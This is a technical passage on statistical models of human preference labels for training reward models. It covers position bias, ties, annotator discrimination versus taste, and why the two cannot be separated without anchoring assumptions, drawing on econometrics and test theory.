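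Liu, Lu and Sun say that identification requires ψ₀ not to be zero everywhere, and their Assumption 2 requires nothing more of ψ₀. The age example meets this condition, but identification still fails. Their Assumptions 4 and 5 exclude the example. Assumption 5 requires that the data still carry information about θ in every direction after we allow for not knowing δ. In the example, the data carry none about the length of θ, because a change in δ can always offset a change in that length. Assumption 4 limits how strongly the estimates of θ and δ depend on each other, and the example necessarily exceeds the limit. An analyst can avoid the problem by leaving one category of each trait out of ψ.

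To fit the model, Liu, Lu and Sun also alternate small steps, first in θ and then in δ. The update formulas printed with the algorithm omit ψ₀, and without it the scale problem would return, but the derivation in their appendix includes it. They prove that the estimates approach the true values if the starting point is close enough, and that the estimation errors become normally distributed in large samples, which yields confidence intervals for both the reward and the trait coefficients.

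In simulations with a single trait v drawn from a standard normal distribution, the true discrimination was v + v³/2 + v²/3. This has the same sign as v, so half of the simulated annotators tended to prefer the worse response. The 95% intervals contained the true parameters 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% of the time for 200, 400 and 600 comparisons. The intervals were wide, averaging 2.5 in length with 200 comparisons, while the reward weights were between 0.25 and 0.5. The method could tell which half was reversed because it was given the coefficient of v, +1, in advance, which a developer would rarely know for a real trait.

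For the real-data test, Liu, Lu and Sun converted the ratings from the first turn of each PRISM conversation into 42,306 comparisons, with features from OPT-1.3B, a small open-weight language model. Discrimination, which they call rationality, was higher than in the baseline groups by 0.188 for annotators aged 35 to 44, 0.283 for those aged 55 to 64, 0.203 for people somewhat familiar with language models, and only 0.009 for fluent English speakers. It was 0.079 lower for people unsure whether they had used a language model directly. Liu, Lu and Sun report that all these effects are statistically significant.

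The confidence intervals look too narrow. For ages 35 to 44 the interval is 0.183 to 0.192, which implies a standard error of about 0.002. The information each comparison gives about such a coefficient is at most a quarter of the squared reward gap. The two examples that Liu, Lu and Sun print have gaps of 0.02 and 1.55. Even if all 42,306 comparisons had come from this one age group and had the larger gap, the standard error would be at least 0.006. Unless the gaps in PRISM were several times larger, the effect of fluent English is probably indistinguishable from zero. The intervals also treat the comparisons as independent, although they came from 1,500 people.

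Another oddity is that the fit uses the first entry in the list of traits as ψ₀, so that entry's coefficient is 1 by definition. If the entry is a constant, the baseline group has a discrimination of 1, which is sensible. If it is a trait, as the description suggests, annotators in the baseline category for every trait have a discrimination of zero, and the sign of the reward depends on assuming that this first trait sharpens judgment.

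Liu, Lu and Sun then use the uncertainty in the reward to choose the best of several responses, taking the one with the highest lower confidence limit instead of the highest estimate. A separate reward model scored the cautious choices higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, by at most about 3%. Both methods in each comparison used the same fitted reward, so the experiment does not measure what modeling discrimination contributed.

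### Position bias

Suppose annotators who see the longer necklace response first choose it 66% of the time, and those who see it second choose it 54% of the time. In the general equation, position bias b adds to the latent comparison when the response comes first and subtracts from it when the response comes second. With g for the gap between the responses, α for discrimination and no differences between annotators,

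αg + b = Φ⁻¹(0.66) ≈ 0.41 and αg − b = Φ⁻¹(0.54) ≈ 0.10.

Half the sum gives αg ≈ 0.26, and half the difference gives b ≈ 0.16. If the longer response had always come first, we would have had only the first equation, and an analyst who ignored position would have overestimated the gap by more than half. The same problem arises if one model's responses always appear on the left, because the estimate of that model's worth then includes its position advantage.

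A developer can avoid this by randomizing the order and recording it, without having to show anyone the same pair twice. Under random ordering, the better response is equally likely to come first or second, so across many pairs, if the first response's share of choices differs from 50%, the difference must come from position bias. The share understates the bias, because position rarely changes the choice when the gap between the responses is large. With b = 0.16, about 56% of choices would go to the first response if all the pairs were evenly matched, and about 54% if αg varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1.

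Models of home advantage in sport usually have one coefficient for all teams, but annotators may differ more than that. Position bias can depend on their traits, for instance through

bₐ = β₀ + βᵀv + a random departure.

Random ordering still identifies the coefficients because it balances the order within every age group. Estimating each person's bias separately is much harder. The share of labels favoring the response shown first has a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point in 40,000 labels, but 3.7 points in one annotator's 184 labels, so a share of 54% for that annotator could easily be chance.

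The same bias also affects judgments more when an annotator's discrimination α is low. Content outweighs position only when the gap between the responses exceeds b/α. With b = 0.2, that threshold is 0.1 for an annotator with α = 2 and 0.4 for one with α = 0.5. An annotator with α = 0 responds to position alone.

### Ties and grades of preference

A model that allows ties needs a cut-point τ, like the one for the undecided Vienna students. The annotator calls a tie when z lies between −τ and τ. A five-point scale like MultiPref's needs a second, larger cut-point to separate slight from strong preferences.

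Cut-points measure an annotator's habits in using the response scale. If two options have equal latent value, the probability of a tie is 2Φ(τ) − 1, where τ is the cut-point. This is 13% at the Vienna students' cut-point of 0.160 and 38% for a person with a cut-point of 0.5. People may also use only some of the available grades, as Cattelan notes from earlier work on consumer preferences, and a "strong" preference carries less information if the annotator never marks "slight". The model can therefore let the cut-points depend on the annotator's traits and a random term. Modeling the logarithm of τ keeps τ positive.

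An annotator may call ties often because of a large cut-point or low discrimination, and comparing tie rates across pairs of differing difficulty can distinguish the two causes. Suppose two annotators both have τ = 0.5, but one has a discrimination of 1 and the other 0.5. Both call a tie in 38% of evenly matched pairs. At a gap of 2, the annotator with the higher discrimination calls a tie in 6% of pairs, and the other does in 24%.

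Discarding ties before training distorts estimates of annotators' discrimination. At a gap of 0.5, an annotator with a discrimination of 1 who may not call ties chooses the better response 69% of the time. With ties allowed and τ = 0.5, the same annotator chooses the better response in 50% of cases, the worse in 16%, and neither in 34%. If the ties are then dropped, the better response is chosen in 76% of the remaining cases, as if the annotator's discrimination were 1.4. An annotator who often calls ties would therefore seem more discerning than an equally discerning one who never does.

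### Negative discrimination

An annotator with negative discrimination αₐ tends to choose the response with the lower worth. Jin and colleagues treat such annotators as adversaries trying to reverse the ranking. Under this interpretation, the size of αₐ measures an annotator's accuracy and its sign indicates whether the annotator is trustworthy. Liu, Lu and Sun describe a discrimination of zero or less as "non-expert or even adversarial behavior".

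The likelihood is the same under both descriptions and under a third, in which the annotator holds the opposite values. This is the mirror-image ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and more labels from the same person cannot resolve it. In the general equation, a discrimination of −1 has the same effect as a discrimination of 1 with a taste shift of uₐᵢ = −2μᵢ, since (μᵢ − μⱼ) − 2(μᵢ − μⱼ) = −(μᵢ − μⱼ).

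The choice of description strongly affects the estimated reward. Suppose 100 annotators compare cautious responses with direct ones. Seventy prefer caution and 30 prefer directness, and each person chooses their preferred kind 69% of the time. Caution wins about 58% of all choices, so a pooled model estimates its lead at 0.19. Given enough labels per person, the heterogeneous model assigns a discrimination of 1 to the majority and −1 to the minority, and estimates caution's lead at 0.5. It counts each choice of a direct response by one of the 30 as evidence for caution. If 70 had preferred directness instead, the same procedure would have rated directness higher and labeled the cautious annotators adversarial.

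Requiring every discrimination to be positive, as Xie and colleagues do, keeps the model from reversing the meaning of votes but does not restore their weight. The best fit then gives the 30 a discrimination close to zero, so the model treats their votes as guesses, and caution's lead is still about 0.5.

All these models, including Crowd-BT, assume that there is one true ranking and that annotators differ only in how accurately they report it. That is reasonable for some tasks. Jin and colleagues chose to test on country populations rather than movies because population has an agreed answer, while movie rankings depend on personal preference. An annotator who keeps choosing the smaller country has probably misread the question. Liu, Lu and Sun make the same assumption about PRISM, even though it includes conversations about values and controversial subjects. They aim to learn a single reward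 for everyone, and they distinguish this from work that gives each annotator a separate reward model. Xie and colleagues restrict their method to tasks such as rating the difficulty of delivery routes, where they attribute disagreement among couriers to "heterogeneity in expertise rather than fundamental subjective preferences". They leave for future work cases in which experts are polarized and several consensus rankings may be needed.

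## Telling sharpness of judgment from taste

A model that gives each annotator a discrimination parameter but assumes one true ranking attributes all lasting disagreement to poor judgment, while a model with random tastes and equal discrimination attributes it to taste. Including both terms and estimating from the labels how much disagreement belongs to each works less well than one might hope.

### Three crowds with the same vote

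Suppose again that 60 of 100 annotators choose the longer necklace response. Three quite different crowds would produce this vote:

- In a careless crowd, everyone values the longer response more by 1 unit but has a discrimination of only 0.25. Each person chooses it with probability Φ(0.25 × 1) ≈ 0.60.
- In a nearly indifferent crowd, everyone has a discrimination of 1, but the longer response leads by only 0.25. The probability is Φ(1 × 0.25), which is the same number.
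- In a divided crowd, everyone has a discrimination of 1. About 64% value the longer response more by 1 unit, and 36% value the shorter one more by 1 unit. The average probability is 0.64 × Φ(1) + 0.36 × Φ(−1) ≈ 0.60.

Each annotator now judges the pair a second time, with a new error, and then judges another pair in which everyone values the first response 2 units more.

| Crowd | Choose the longer response | Make the same choice twice | Choose the better response in the other pair |
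|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 60% | 52% | 69% |
| Nearly indifferent | 60% | 52% | 98% |
| Divided | 60% | 73% | 98% |

Repeating the judgment distinguishes the divided crowd from one whose members all lean toward the longer response and differ only in how sharply they judge. If 60% of votes favor the longer response, the second crowd's self-agreement cannot exceed 60%, so it could not reach 73%. The maximum occurs when 20% of people always choose the longer response and the other 80% choose at random, which gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. Self-agreement above 60% therefore means that some people lean toward the shorter response, unless people remembered their first answers or clicked the same side out of habit.

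The other pair serves as an anchor. It distinguishes carelessness from indifference only because we assume that its gap is 2. Without that assumption, we couldn't tell a careless crowd with gaps of 1 and 2 from a sharp crowd with gaps of 0.25 and 0.5, no matter how many times they judged these two pairs.

### Why the labels identify only a product

Economists encountered this problem in surveys that ask people to choose between products or travel routes. They call discrimination "scale", and they usually use mixed logit models, which are logistic models where each person has random weights on the features of the options. Around 2010, many of them hoped to estimate variation in scale separately from variation in taste. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (2012), concluded that the two could not be separated.

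Let tₐ be the full list of weights that annotator a gives to the features of a response, including whatever part of those weights everyone shares. Leaving position bias aside, the latent comparison is αₐtₐ·(fᵢ − fⱼ) + εₐᵢⱼ. The argument then has five steps:

1. Discrimination and taste affect an annotator's choice probabilities only through the product θₐ = αₐtₐ.
2. Even unlimited labels from every annotator would therefore identify only θₐ for each person, and with it the distribution of θ in the population.
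3. A high discrimination enlarges all of a person's weights in the same proportion. If discrimination varies, the entries of θ are large together for some people and small together for others, which is a form of correlation.
4. A population in which everyone has the same discrimination, but tastes themselves have that correlation, has the same distribution of θ and produces the same labels.
5. The labels therefore cannot show how much of the correlation comes from discrimination.

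Suppose a model has two features, the number of factual errors a response avoids and its length in hundreds of words. One annotator has a discrimination of 2 and weights of 0.5 and 0.1 on these features. Another has a discrimination of 1 and weights of 1 and 0.2. If one response has one error fewer than the other but is 100 words shorter, each annotator prefers it with probability Φ(1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.79. Their probabilities match on every other pair too, because discrimination times weight is the same for both annotators. We therefore can't tell from their choices whether an annotator is a careful reader with moderate views or an ordinary reader with strong views.

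*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) illustrates the third and fourth steps with energy-efficient appliances. People who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap financing, which makes the two weights positively correlated. People who dislike borrowing may prefer rebates, which pushes the correlation down. Variation in scale pushes it up again. If the estimated correlation is 0.3, it combines all three effects, and the data do not show how much each contributed. Likewise, a positive correlation between annotators' weights on accuracy and clear formatting could arise because people who care about one tend to care about the other, or only because some people read more closely.

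The fourth step is the one to question, because it assumes that tastes can follow any distribution. An analyst who instead assumes that tastes for different features are independent must attribute any correlation to scale, but that conclusion comes from the assumption of independence.

### The same Danish travelers, with and without variation in scale

Hess and Rose use a 2004 Danish survey to show how much depends on such assumptions. In the survey, 2,197 people made 17,020 choices, at most eight each, between two routes that differed in travel time and cost.

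They began with a logit model in which everyone has the same weights on time and cost. Adding only a random scale raised the log-likelihood (a measure of fit, where higher is better) from −11,378.7 to −10,257.3, a very large improvement for one extra parameter. But scale was the only thing the model allowed to vary, so any differences in how much people minded paying or waiting would have had to appear as differences in scale too. The improvement was therefore not evidence that scale varied. The restriction also affected the estimates of average tastes, and the value of an hour of travel time fell from about 38 Danish kroner to less than 9.

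Hess and Rose next allowed tastes to vary, using normal distributions. Adding a random scale to a model with correlated tastes still improved the log-likelihood, by 306.7 units. They point out that the larger model could have fitted better simply because normal distributions describe people's weights on time and cost badly. The scale had a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normal, and multiplying normally distributed tastes by such a scale gives a skewed distribution with long tails. Earlier researchers would have taken the better fit as proof that scale varied and that the model had separated it from taste.

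They made everything lognormal to remove this difference. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so adding a random scale no longer changes the shape of the distribution. The table shows the four models they compared, with variances and covariances calculated from their estimates.

| Model | Log-likelihood | Variance of log scale | Variance of log θ, time | Variance of log θ, cost | Covariance |
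|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tastes, fixed scale | −9,462.8 | 0 | 1.40 | 2.76 | 0 |
| Correlated tastes, fixed scale | −9,326.7 | 0 | 3.56 | 5.39 | 3.28 |
| Independent tastes, random scale | −9,326.5 | 3.44 | 3.61 | 5.61 | 3.44 |
| Correlated tastes, random scale | −9,323.9 | 0.01 | 3.63 | 5.63 | 3.45 |

The last three models fit almost equally well and imply nearly the same distribution of θ. Hess and Rose attribute the small differences to simulation error. But a researcher who fitted only the third model would report large and highly significant variation in scale, while one who fitted only the fourth would report none.

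Since log θ = log α + log t for each feature, the variance of log scale (log α) adds to every variance and covariance of log θ. With two features, the data can identify two variances and one covariance, but the last model in the table has four unknowns: the variance of log scale, the variances of the two log tastes (log t) and their covariance. We can raise the first by any amount and lower the other three by the same amount, as long as the result is still a valid covariance matrix. More features would not help, because the model would still have one more unknown than the data can identify.

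### The case for a separate scale

Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, had made the most influential attempt to include both kinds of variation. In the notation used here, their model gives person a the weights

θₐ = αₐt + γeₐ + (1 − γ)αₐeₐ,

where t is the average taste, eₐ is the person's normally distributed departure from it, and αₐ is a lognormal scale with mean 1. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines whether scale also multiplies the personal departures. At γ = 0 it multiplies everything, so that θₐ = αₐ(t + eₐ).

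Fiebig and colleagues compared this model with mixed logit on ten surveys about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. In all ten, a model with random scale did better than mixed logit with normally distributed tastes by two criteria that penalize extra parameters. In one set of 20 simulated datasets, the true spread of the log scale was 0.890 and their average estimate was 0.891. They also simulated 80 datasets with varying tastes, half of them with random scale. BIC, one of the two criteria, correctly indicated whether scale varied in 68 of the 80.

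Their best evidence comes from individual behavior. In one pizza survey, 328 people made 32 choices each. Of these people, 24 always chose fresh ingredients whatever else was on offer, and 27 always chose the cheaper pizza. Others seemed to respond to almost none of the pizza's attributes. The generalized model fitted both extremes better than mixed logit did. If one of two otherwise identical delivery services switched to fresh ingredients and raised its price by $4, the generalized model predicted that about 8% of people would be practically certain to choose it and 5% practically certain not to. Mixed logit predicted that essentially nobody would be that certain either way.

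These results show that normal distributions miss something important, but not that the missing thing is scale. The fitted model has long tails because it multiplies a lognormal variable by a normal one, and any other distribution of tastes with the same tails would predict the same customers. Hess and Train explain that such a model separates scale from taste only by their assumed distributions, so the estimated scale absorbs whatever variation looks more lognormal than normal. The simulations show only that the method recovers its parameters when its assumptions are true, since the simulated people had exactly the lognormal scales and normal tastes that the model assumes.

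Another problem is that most applications of the generalized model assume that a person's departures from the average weights are independent of each other. With ten features, a full mixed logit has 45 correlations between weights, but the generalized model has only one parameter to represent them all. Hess and Train argue that this parameter will pick up correlation from any source and usually be statistically significant, whether or not scale varies.

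The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than this suggests. Fiebig and colleagues acknowledge that variation in scale is observationally equivalent to people's weights rising and falling in proportion, and they call it a common misconception that the two are fundamentally different. Hess and Rose accept that scale probably varies. A developer who only wants to predict annotators' choices can follow both sides' advice by allowing correlated weights and long-tailed distributions. The dispute matters when the developer wants to discount some annotators as careless, because that decision depends on how αₐ is interpreted.

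Fiebig and colleagues left constant terms, such as a general liking for one brand, outside the scale, partly because the estimates often became extremely large when they were included. Hess and Train object that a person whose choices are merely noisier should respond less to everything, constants included. The general equation for annotators also leaves a constant, position bias, outside αₐ. So αₐ describes how strongly an annotator responds to content, and it would equal a pure noise level only if position bias shrank along with it.

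Sorting annotators into a few groups, each with its own weights, does not avoid the problem. Some researchers have extended such models to include sharper and less sharp members within each group. But a model with three taste groups and two levels of sharpness has six groups in total, and an ordinary model with six unrestricted groups can reproduce it.

### What the labels can establish

Labels can refute the claim that annotators differ only in sharpness, because that claim requires their weights to be proportional to one another. Suppose one annotator has weights of 1 and 0.2 on accuracy and length, and another has 1 and −0.2. No positive discrimination αₐ can turn one set of weights into the other, so the two must differ in taste, in the broad sense that includes biases toward a feature. The claim that annotators differ only in taste is impossible to refute, because a model that sets every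 αₐ to 1 and puts all differences between annotators into their tastes always fits at least as well.

Hess and Train describe a way to test whether scale alone explains the correlation among weights. An analyst fits one model with unrestricted correlations and another with only the correlation that scale would create, using the same distribution for each weight in both. If the data do not reject the second model, the most the analyst can conclude is that the pattern is consistent with scale as the only source of correlation, since there may be too little data to detect other sources. Hess and Train cite Keane and Wasi's comparison of models on ten datasets, in which such restrictions often held, though which ones held varied by dataset.

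What the labels do identify is each annotator's relative weights, because discrimination cancels when we divide one entry of θₐ by another:

θₐ,length / θₐ,accuracy = tₐ,length / tₐ,accuracy.

If one annotator's weights on a factual error and on 100 extra words are 1 and 0.2, and another's are 0.5 and 0.1, both treat 100 extra words as worth a fifth of a factual error. Economists use the same ratio of weights, with price in the denominator, to calculate how much people would pay for an improvement. A developer could use it to find out which annotators would sacrifice accuracy for detail, or friendliness for brevity, without knowing how carefully any of them read.

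An individual annotator's ratio of weights is hard to estimate precisely. Consider an annotator with θ-weights of 0.5 on accuracy and 0.2 on length, a ratio of 0.4. Suppose that the differences between responses in accuracy and length vary independently, with standard deviations of one error and 100 words. After 184 labels, roughly the average in MultiPref, the standard error of the ratio is at least 0.2. For an annotator with the same tastes but half the discrimination, it is 0.4, as large as the ratio itself. After 16 labels, closer to what a PRISM participant provides, even the sharper annotator's ratio has a standard error of almost 0.7. Estimates for a whole population are more precise, but estimating an individual's ratio takes many labels, and it takes more when the annotator is less careful.

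When discrimination is zero, tastes cannot be estimated, and a careless analysis can hide this. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated 5,000 datasets in which one group had real preferences and the other chose at random. They showed that an analyst who allows the groups to differ in scale could wrongly conclude that both have the same preferences, because weights near zero are roughly proportional to any other weights, with a scale factor close to zero. They illustrate the problem with a real survey of 318 people about compensating for damage to marine wildlife, in which they identified 68 people who appeared to have chosen at random. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting the rescaled weights for every group, so that readers can see when a supposedly shared preference is close to zero in one of them.

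The choice of denominator also matters. Hess and Train warn that the average of the ratio does not exist if the distribution of the price weight, their denominator, includes zero, so accuracy would be a bad reference feature if some annotators ignored it. Using the accuracy weight itself to measure discrimination makes accuracy an anchor. This is valid if everyone values accuracy equally, but the labels cannot test whether they do.

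A low θ on every feature may also mean that the annotator is following a preference the model doesn't measure. Hess and Train define scale by the influence of factors outside the model relative to those inside it, so an annotator who consistently prefers the funnier response will appear careless in a model with no measure of humor. Repeating the same comparisons would reveal this annotator's consistency, since people who follow an unmeasured taste make the same choice twice. Other people do contradict themselves. Fiebig and colleagues mention some who chose A over B and later chose B over an improved version of A. But repetition measures only how strong someone's preferences are relative to their momentary errors, so annotators with weak preferences and annotators who barely read the responses will both contradict themselves often.

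Hess and Rose's argument concerns random variation in scale. It applies less to models in which scale depends on recorded traits, and to separate measurements of how carefully people answered. But they caution that a trait's estimated effect on scale can still include differences in taste.

### Reward models with a varying noise level

The same limit applies to recent methods that let noise vary between comparisons, prompts or responses. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, modify direct preference optimization, which normally multiplies every reward gap Δr by one fixed number β before converting it to a probability. They draw β from a lognormal or gamma distribution instead and average:

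P(y₁ over y₂) = E[σ(βΔr)].

They interpret the spread of β as variation in how strongly people hold their preferences. But the model has only one reward, and β is always positive, so all annotators must agree on which response is better. It can represent the divided crowd only as a group that slightly prefers the longer response. Hess and Rose began with this model, in which only scale can vary, so any variation in taste that affects the fit will affect the estimated spread of β. The typical size of β is also arbitrary, like that of discrimination in the general equation.

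MixDPO may still be useful for training. Imai and colleagues report a gain of 11.2 points in aggregate performance for Pythia-2.8B, a small open-weight model, and better average results across demographic groups in PRISM. The benefit may depend on the dataset. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) reran the lognormal version on HelpSteer3, a more recent preference dataset, where it won between 48% and 50% of comparisons against the ordinary method.

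Khorasani and colleagues themselves estimate a noise level q(x) for each prompt x:

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ( [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / q(x) ).

This seems reasonable, since annotators probably judge more erratically when the prompt is unclear. However, multiplying q(x) and all the rewards for that prompt by the same positive number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, and the number can differ for every prompt because annotators never compare responses to different prompts. As with the careless and indifferent crowds, the data can't distinguish a prompt with a gap of 1 and a noise level of 4 from one with a gap of 0.25 and a noise level of 1.

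They then ask whether grades of preference could determine the scale. Suppose each grade corresponds to a known margin c in units of reward, and a comparison has the score (Δr − c)/q, where Δr is the reward gap and q is the noise scale. If the same pair has scores of 1 and 0.5 at margins of 1 and 2, subtracting one score from the other gives 1/q = 0.5, so q is 2 and the reward gap is 3. With only one margin, many combinations of gap and noise would give the same score. They prove that, in general, the scores determine q(x) unless we can assign one number to each response so that the differences between these numbers reproduce every margin. This is always possible for a single pair of distinct responses with one margin.

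The condition fails for almost all prompts in current datasets. Khorasani and colleagues checked the training data of two and found that it held for none of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 and 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3. Even those 12 are not enough to tell sharpness from taste, because the theorem assumes the scores are known, and the labels do not provide them.

In practice, they use a small neural network to predict q from features of the prompt, which shares information between prompts. They caution that the estimates may reflect unclear instructions, difficult tasks or errors in their auxiliary models. They also prove that differences in how much response lengths vary can by themselves produce different values of q, so they divide each response's reward by its length. The estimates seem to improve training even though it is unclear what they measure. In a test on 800 prompts, a model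 trained with the learned noise levels and the length adjustment beat ordinary direct preference optimization 65% of the time, compared with 57% for the same method with constant noise.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, return to Thurstone's Case III and give each response a mean r and a standard deviation s. Multiplying every r and s by the same positive constant again leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. They add labels for whether each response is above a low and a high threshold of quality. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds them with probabilities of 84% and 50%, then r/s = 1 and (r − 1)/s = 0, so r and s are both 1. If the probabilities are 69% and 50%, r is still 1 but s is 2.

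Two thresholds are enough to identify r and s, and Fang and colleagues report better reward models on four datasets. The thresholds came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the scale partly reflects those models. s is a property of the response, estimated from the share of annotators on each side. It could be large because people hold firm and opposite views about the response, or because each of them is unsure. People repeated their choices 73% of the time in the divided crowd and 52% in the careless crowd, but averaging over annotators discards the information about who chose what.

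## When expertise and values vary together

Hess and Rose encourage analysts to explain differences in scale with recorded information about people instead of treating them as random. For preference labels, that would mean using a trait such as medical training to predict how consistently an annotator judges. But medical training can also change what an annotator wants from a response, and knowing who has the training doesn't reveal whether it changed their consistency or their values.

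### One unknown ratio

Suppose experts and novices label many pairs, and let θ₀ and θ₁ be the two groups' weights on the features of a response. With enough labels we know both lists exactly, but each is a product of discrimination and taste. Setting the experts' discrimination to 1 fixes the unit, so θ₀ is also their taste. If the novices' discrimination is c, their taste must be θ₁/c, and their taste shift relative to the experts is θ₁/c − θ₀. The model then predicts the novices' choices from

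c [ θ₀ + (θ₁/c − θ₀) ] · (fᵢ − fⱼ) = θ₁ · (fᵢ − fⱼ).

The ratio c has dropped out. Every positive c gives the same choice probabilities, as long as the taste shift changes with it.

Let the experts' weights be 1.0 for each factual error that a response avoids and 0.5 for every hundred words it saves. The novices' weights are 0.5 for both. Three of the many possible explanations are:

| Novices' discrimination (c) | Novices' taste for accuracy | Novices' taste for brevity | Taste shift (accuracy, brevity) |
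|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5, 0 |
| 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25, +0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0, +0.5 |

In the first row, novices judge as sharply as experts but care half as much about accuracy. In the last row, novices care as much about accuracy as experts do, but they judge half as sharply and value brevity twice as much. No value of c makes both shifts zero, because experts count a hundred extra words as half as bad as one error, while novices count them as equally bad. We can therefore tell from the labels that the groups' tastes differ, but not whether they differ over accuracy, brevity or both.

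The choice of c matters once a developer combines the groups. Averaging the two groups' tastes gives weights of 0.75 per error and 0.5 per 100 words if c is 1, and 1.0 and 0.75 if c is 0.5. A response with one error fewer than its rival but 140 more words scores 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05 higher than the rival if c is 1, and 1.05 − 1.00 = 0.05 lower if c is 0.5.

### Which feature to hold constant

An analyst can determine c by assuming that both groups value one feature, the anchor, equally. Then c is the novices' observed weight on that feature divided by the experts'. This gives a c of 0.5 if the anchor is accuracy and 1 if it is brevity.

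Sociologists have argued about the same choice since Allison (1999) pointed out, in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, that logit coefficients depend on both a variable's effect and the amount of unexplained variation. In Allison's data on biochemists' promotion to associate professor, each published article seemed to help men about twice as much as women. The difference could be due to discrimination, or women's promotions could depend more on factors the model left out, which would shrink all the women's coefficients. To separate these explanations, Allison assumed that at least one variable has the same effect for both sexes.

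*Comparing Logit & Probit Coefficients* (Williams, 2012) reproduces the estimates. For each variable, the last column below shows what an article would be worth to a woman, relative to a man, if Allison's assumption held for that variable.

| Variable assumed to matter equally | Men's coefficient | Women's coefficient | Implied c | Value of an article to women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1.909 | 1.408 | 0.74 | 63% |
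| Duration squared | −0.143 | −0.096 | 0.67 | 69% |
| Selectivity of undergraduate college | 0.216 | 0.055 | 0.26 | 181% |
| Number of articles | 0.074 | 0.034 | 0.46 | 100% |
| Prestige of current job | −0.431 | −0.371 | 0.86 | 54% |

Depending on the anchor, women get about half as much credit for an article as men, or nearly twice as much. Some of these ratios are very imprecise. The women's coefficient for selectivity is smaller than its standard error, and only the coefficients for articles differ significantly between the sexes. But more data would only make each ratio more precise, without showing which one to use.

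Tutz (2019), in *Modelling Heterogeneity*, proposes using the data to choose which coefficients to treat as equal across groups. The analyst first fits a model in which every coefficient may differ between groups, then drops any difference that is not significant and uses the coefficients now treated as equal to estimate the scale. Tutz proves that one equal coefficient is enough to identify c, provided that the variable has some effect. The proof is sound, but the method for finding that coefficient is flawed because it assumes that equal observed coefficients imply equal underlying ones, which holds only if the groups have the same scale. In the example above, experts and novices have the same observed weight on brevity. The procedure would therefore make brevity the anchor and conclude that novices judge as sharply as experts, although they might judge half as sharply and care twice as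 much about it.

The outcome in Tutz's example is whether people consider sport important in their lives. When Tutz held the effects of age and family size equal for men and women, the estimated scale for women was 0.90 times that for men, and the difference was not significant. When Tutz also held the effects of marital status equal, the ratio fell to 0.62 and the difference was highly significant. The second model has the better AIC, which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. It is therefore a good summary of the data, but a model in which sharpness and several tastes all differ between men and women could fit just as well.

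Kuha and Mills argued in 2017 that the problem mostly disappears for researchers who care about the binary outcome itself rather than a latent variable behind it. Their argument suits a developer who only wants to predict choices. Tutz partly agrees, and suggests treating the scale term as something that strengthens or weakens all effects together, without deciding what it means. But a developer who wants to discount poor judgment has to decide what the scale term means.

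### Anchor items in test theory

Psychologists who design tests have worked on a similar problem for decades. If one group does worse on an exam, its members may know less, or some questions may be harder for them for an unrelated reason, such as unfamiliar wording. In the second case, called differential item functioning, people with the same ability but from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. To separate this from real differences in ability, testers use anchor items, which they assume work the same way in every group.

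The connection to annotators is close. If all weights are positive, and t₀ₖ and t₁ₖ are the two groups' tastes for feature k, then

log θ₁ₖ − log θ₀ₖ = log c + (log t₁ₖ − log t₀ₖ).

The term log c applies to all features, like a difference in ability between groups, while the term in parentheses applies to one feature, like a test item that works differently for one group. In both cases, an analyst can add a constant to the shared term and subtract it from every specific term without changing any of the sums.

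Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the field, give an example of how a bad anchor distorts estimates. The first three of five items work alike in both groups, and the fourth and fifth are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 on the logit scale. An analyst who wrongly chooses the fifth item as the anchor will overestimate the second group's average ability by 0.8. The fifth item will then appear to work alike in both groups, while the first three will look harder for the second group by 0.8 and the fourth by 0.2. This account fits the responses exactly as well as the true one.

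When testers don't know which items to trust, they usually assume that most are sound. One version of this assumption chooses the solution with the smallest sum of absolute item differences, which is equivalent to subtracting the median difference. In the example the median is zero, so the rule recovers the truth. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) states the rule as a formal condition for identification. It also notes that assuming the fewest biased items could leave the scale dependent on only two items, so removing either one would make it unidentifiable again.

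With accuracy and brevity as the only features, the median rule does not determine c, because every value from 0.5 to 1 gives the same total. With more features, the rule gives the median ratio of weights. For the biochemists that ratio is 0.67, which would make an article worth 69% as much to a woman as to a man.

The assumption that most items are sound is easier to defend for an exam than for annotators' tastes. Test designers write items to measure one ability and can revise or remove those that experts find faulty. Nobody selects the features of model responses because all annotators value them alike, and a trait such as political outlook could plausibly change how people value refusals, hedging, tone and sources at once. Wallin and Huang list widespread differences, especially those mostly in the same direction, as an unsolved problem for methods without known anchors. They also warn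 about procedures that start from provisional anchors, drop the suspicious ones and repeat. Each set of anchors determines which items look suspicious next, so the procedure can settle on a stable set that is wrong.

Outside information can make such an analysis much more convincing. Wallin, Chen and Moustaki (2023), in *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items*, studied a university test in which some students seemed to have run out of time on the last questions. They did not know which students had been rushed or which questions were affected, so they estimated both by assuming that few questions were affected. Their findings matched a previous study that used a second version of the test with the suspect questions placed earlier. The assumption was plausible because running out of time should mainly affect the end of a test, whereas an annotator's lack of time or knowledge could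 affect any pair.

### Traits that might change only sharpness

A trait can also determine c if it affects only sharpness, because it then multiplies every weight by c. As with individual annotators, checking whether the weights are proportional can rule out this assumption but not confirm it. In the example, expertise fails the check because the weight on accuracy differs between the groups and the weight on brevity does not.

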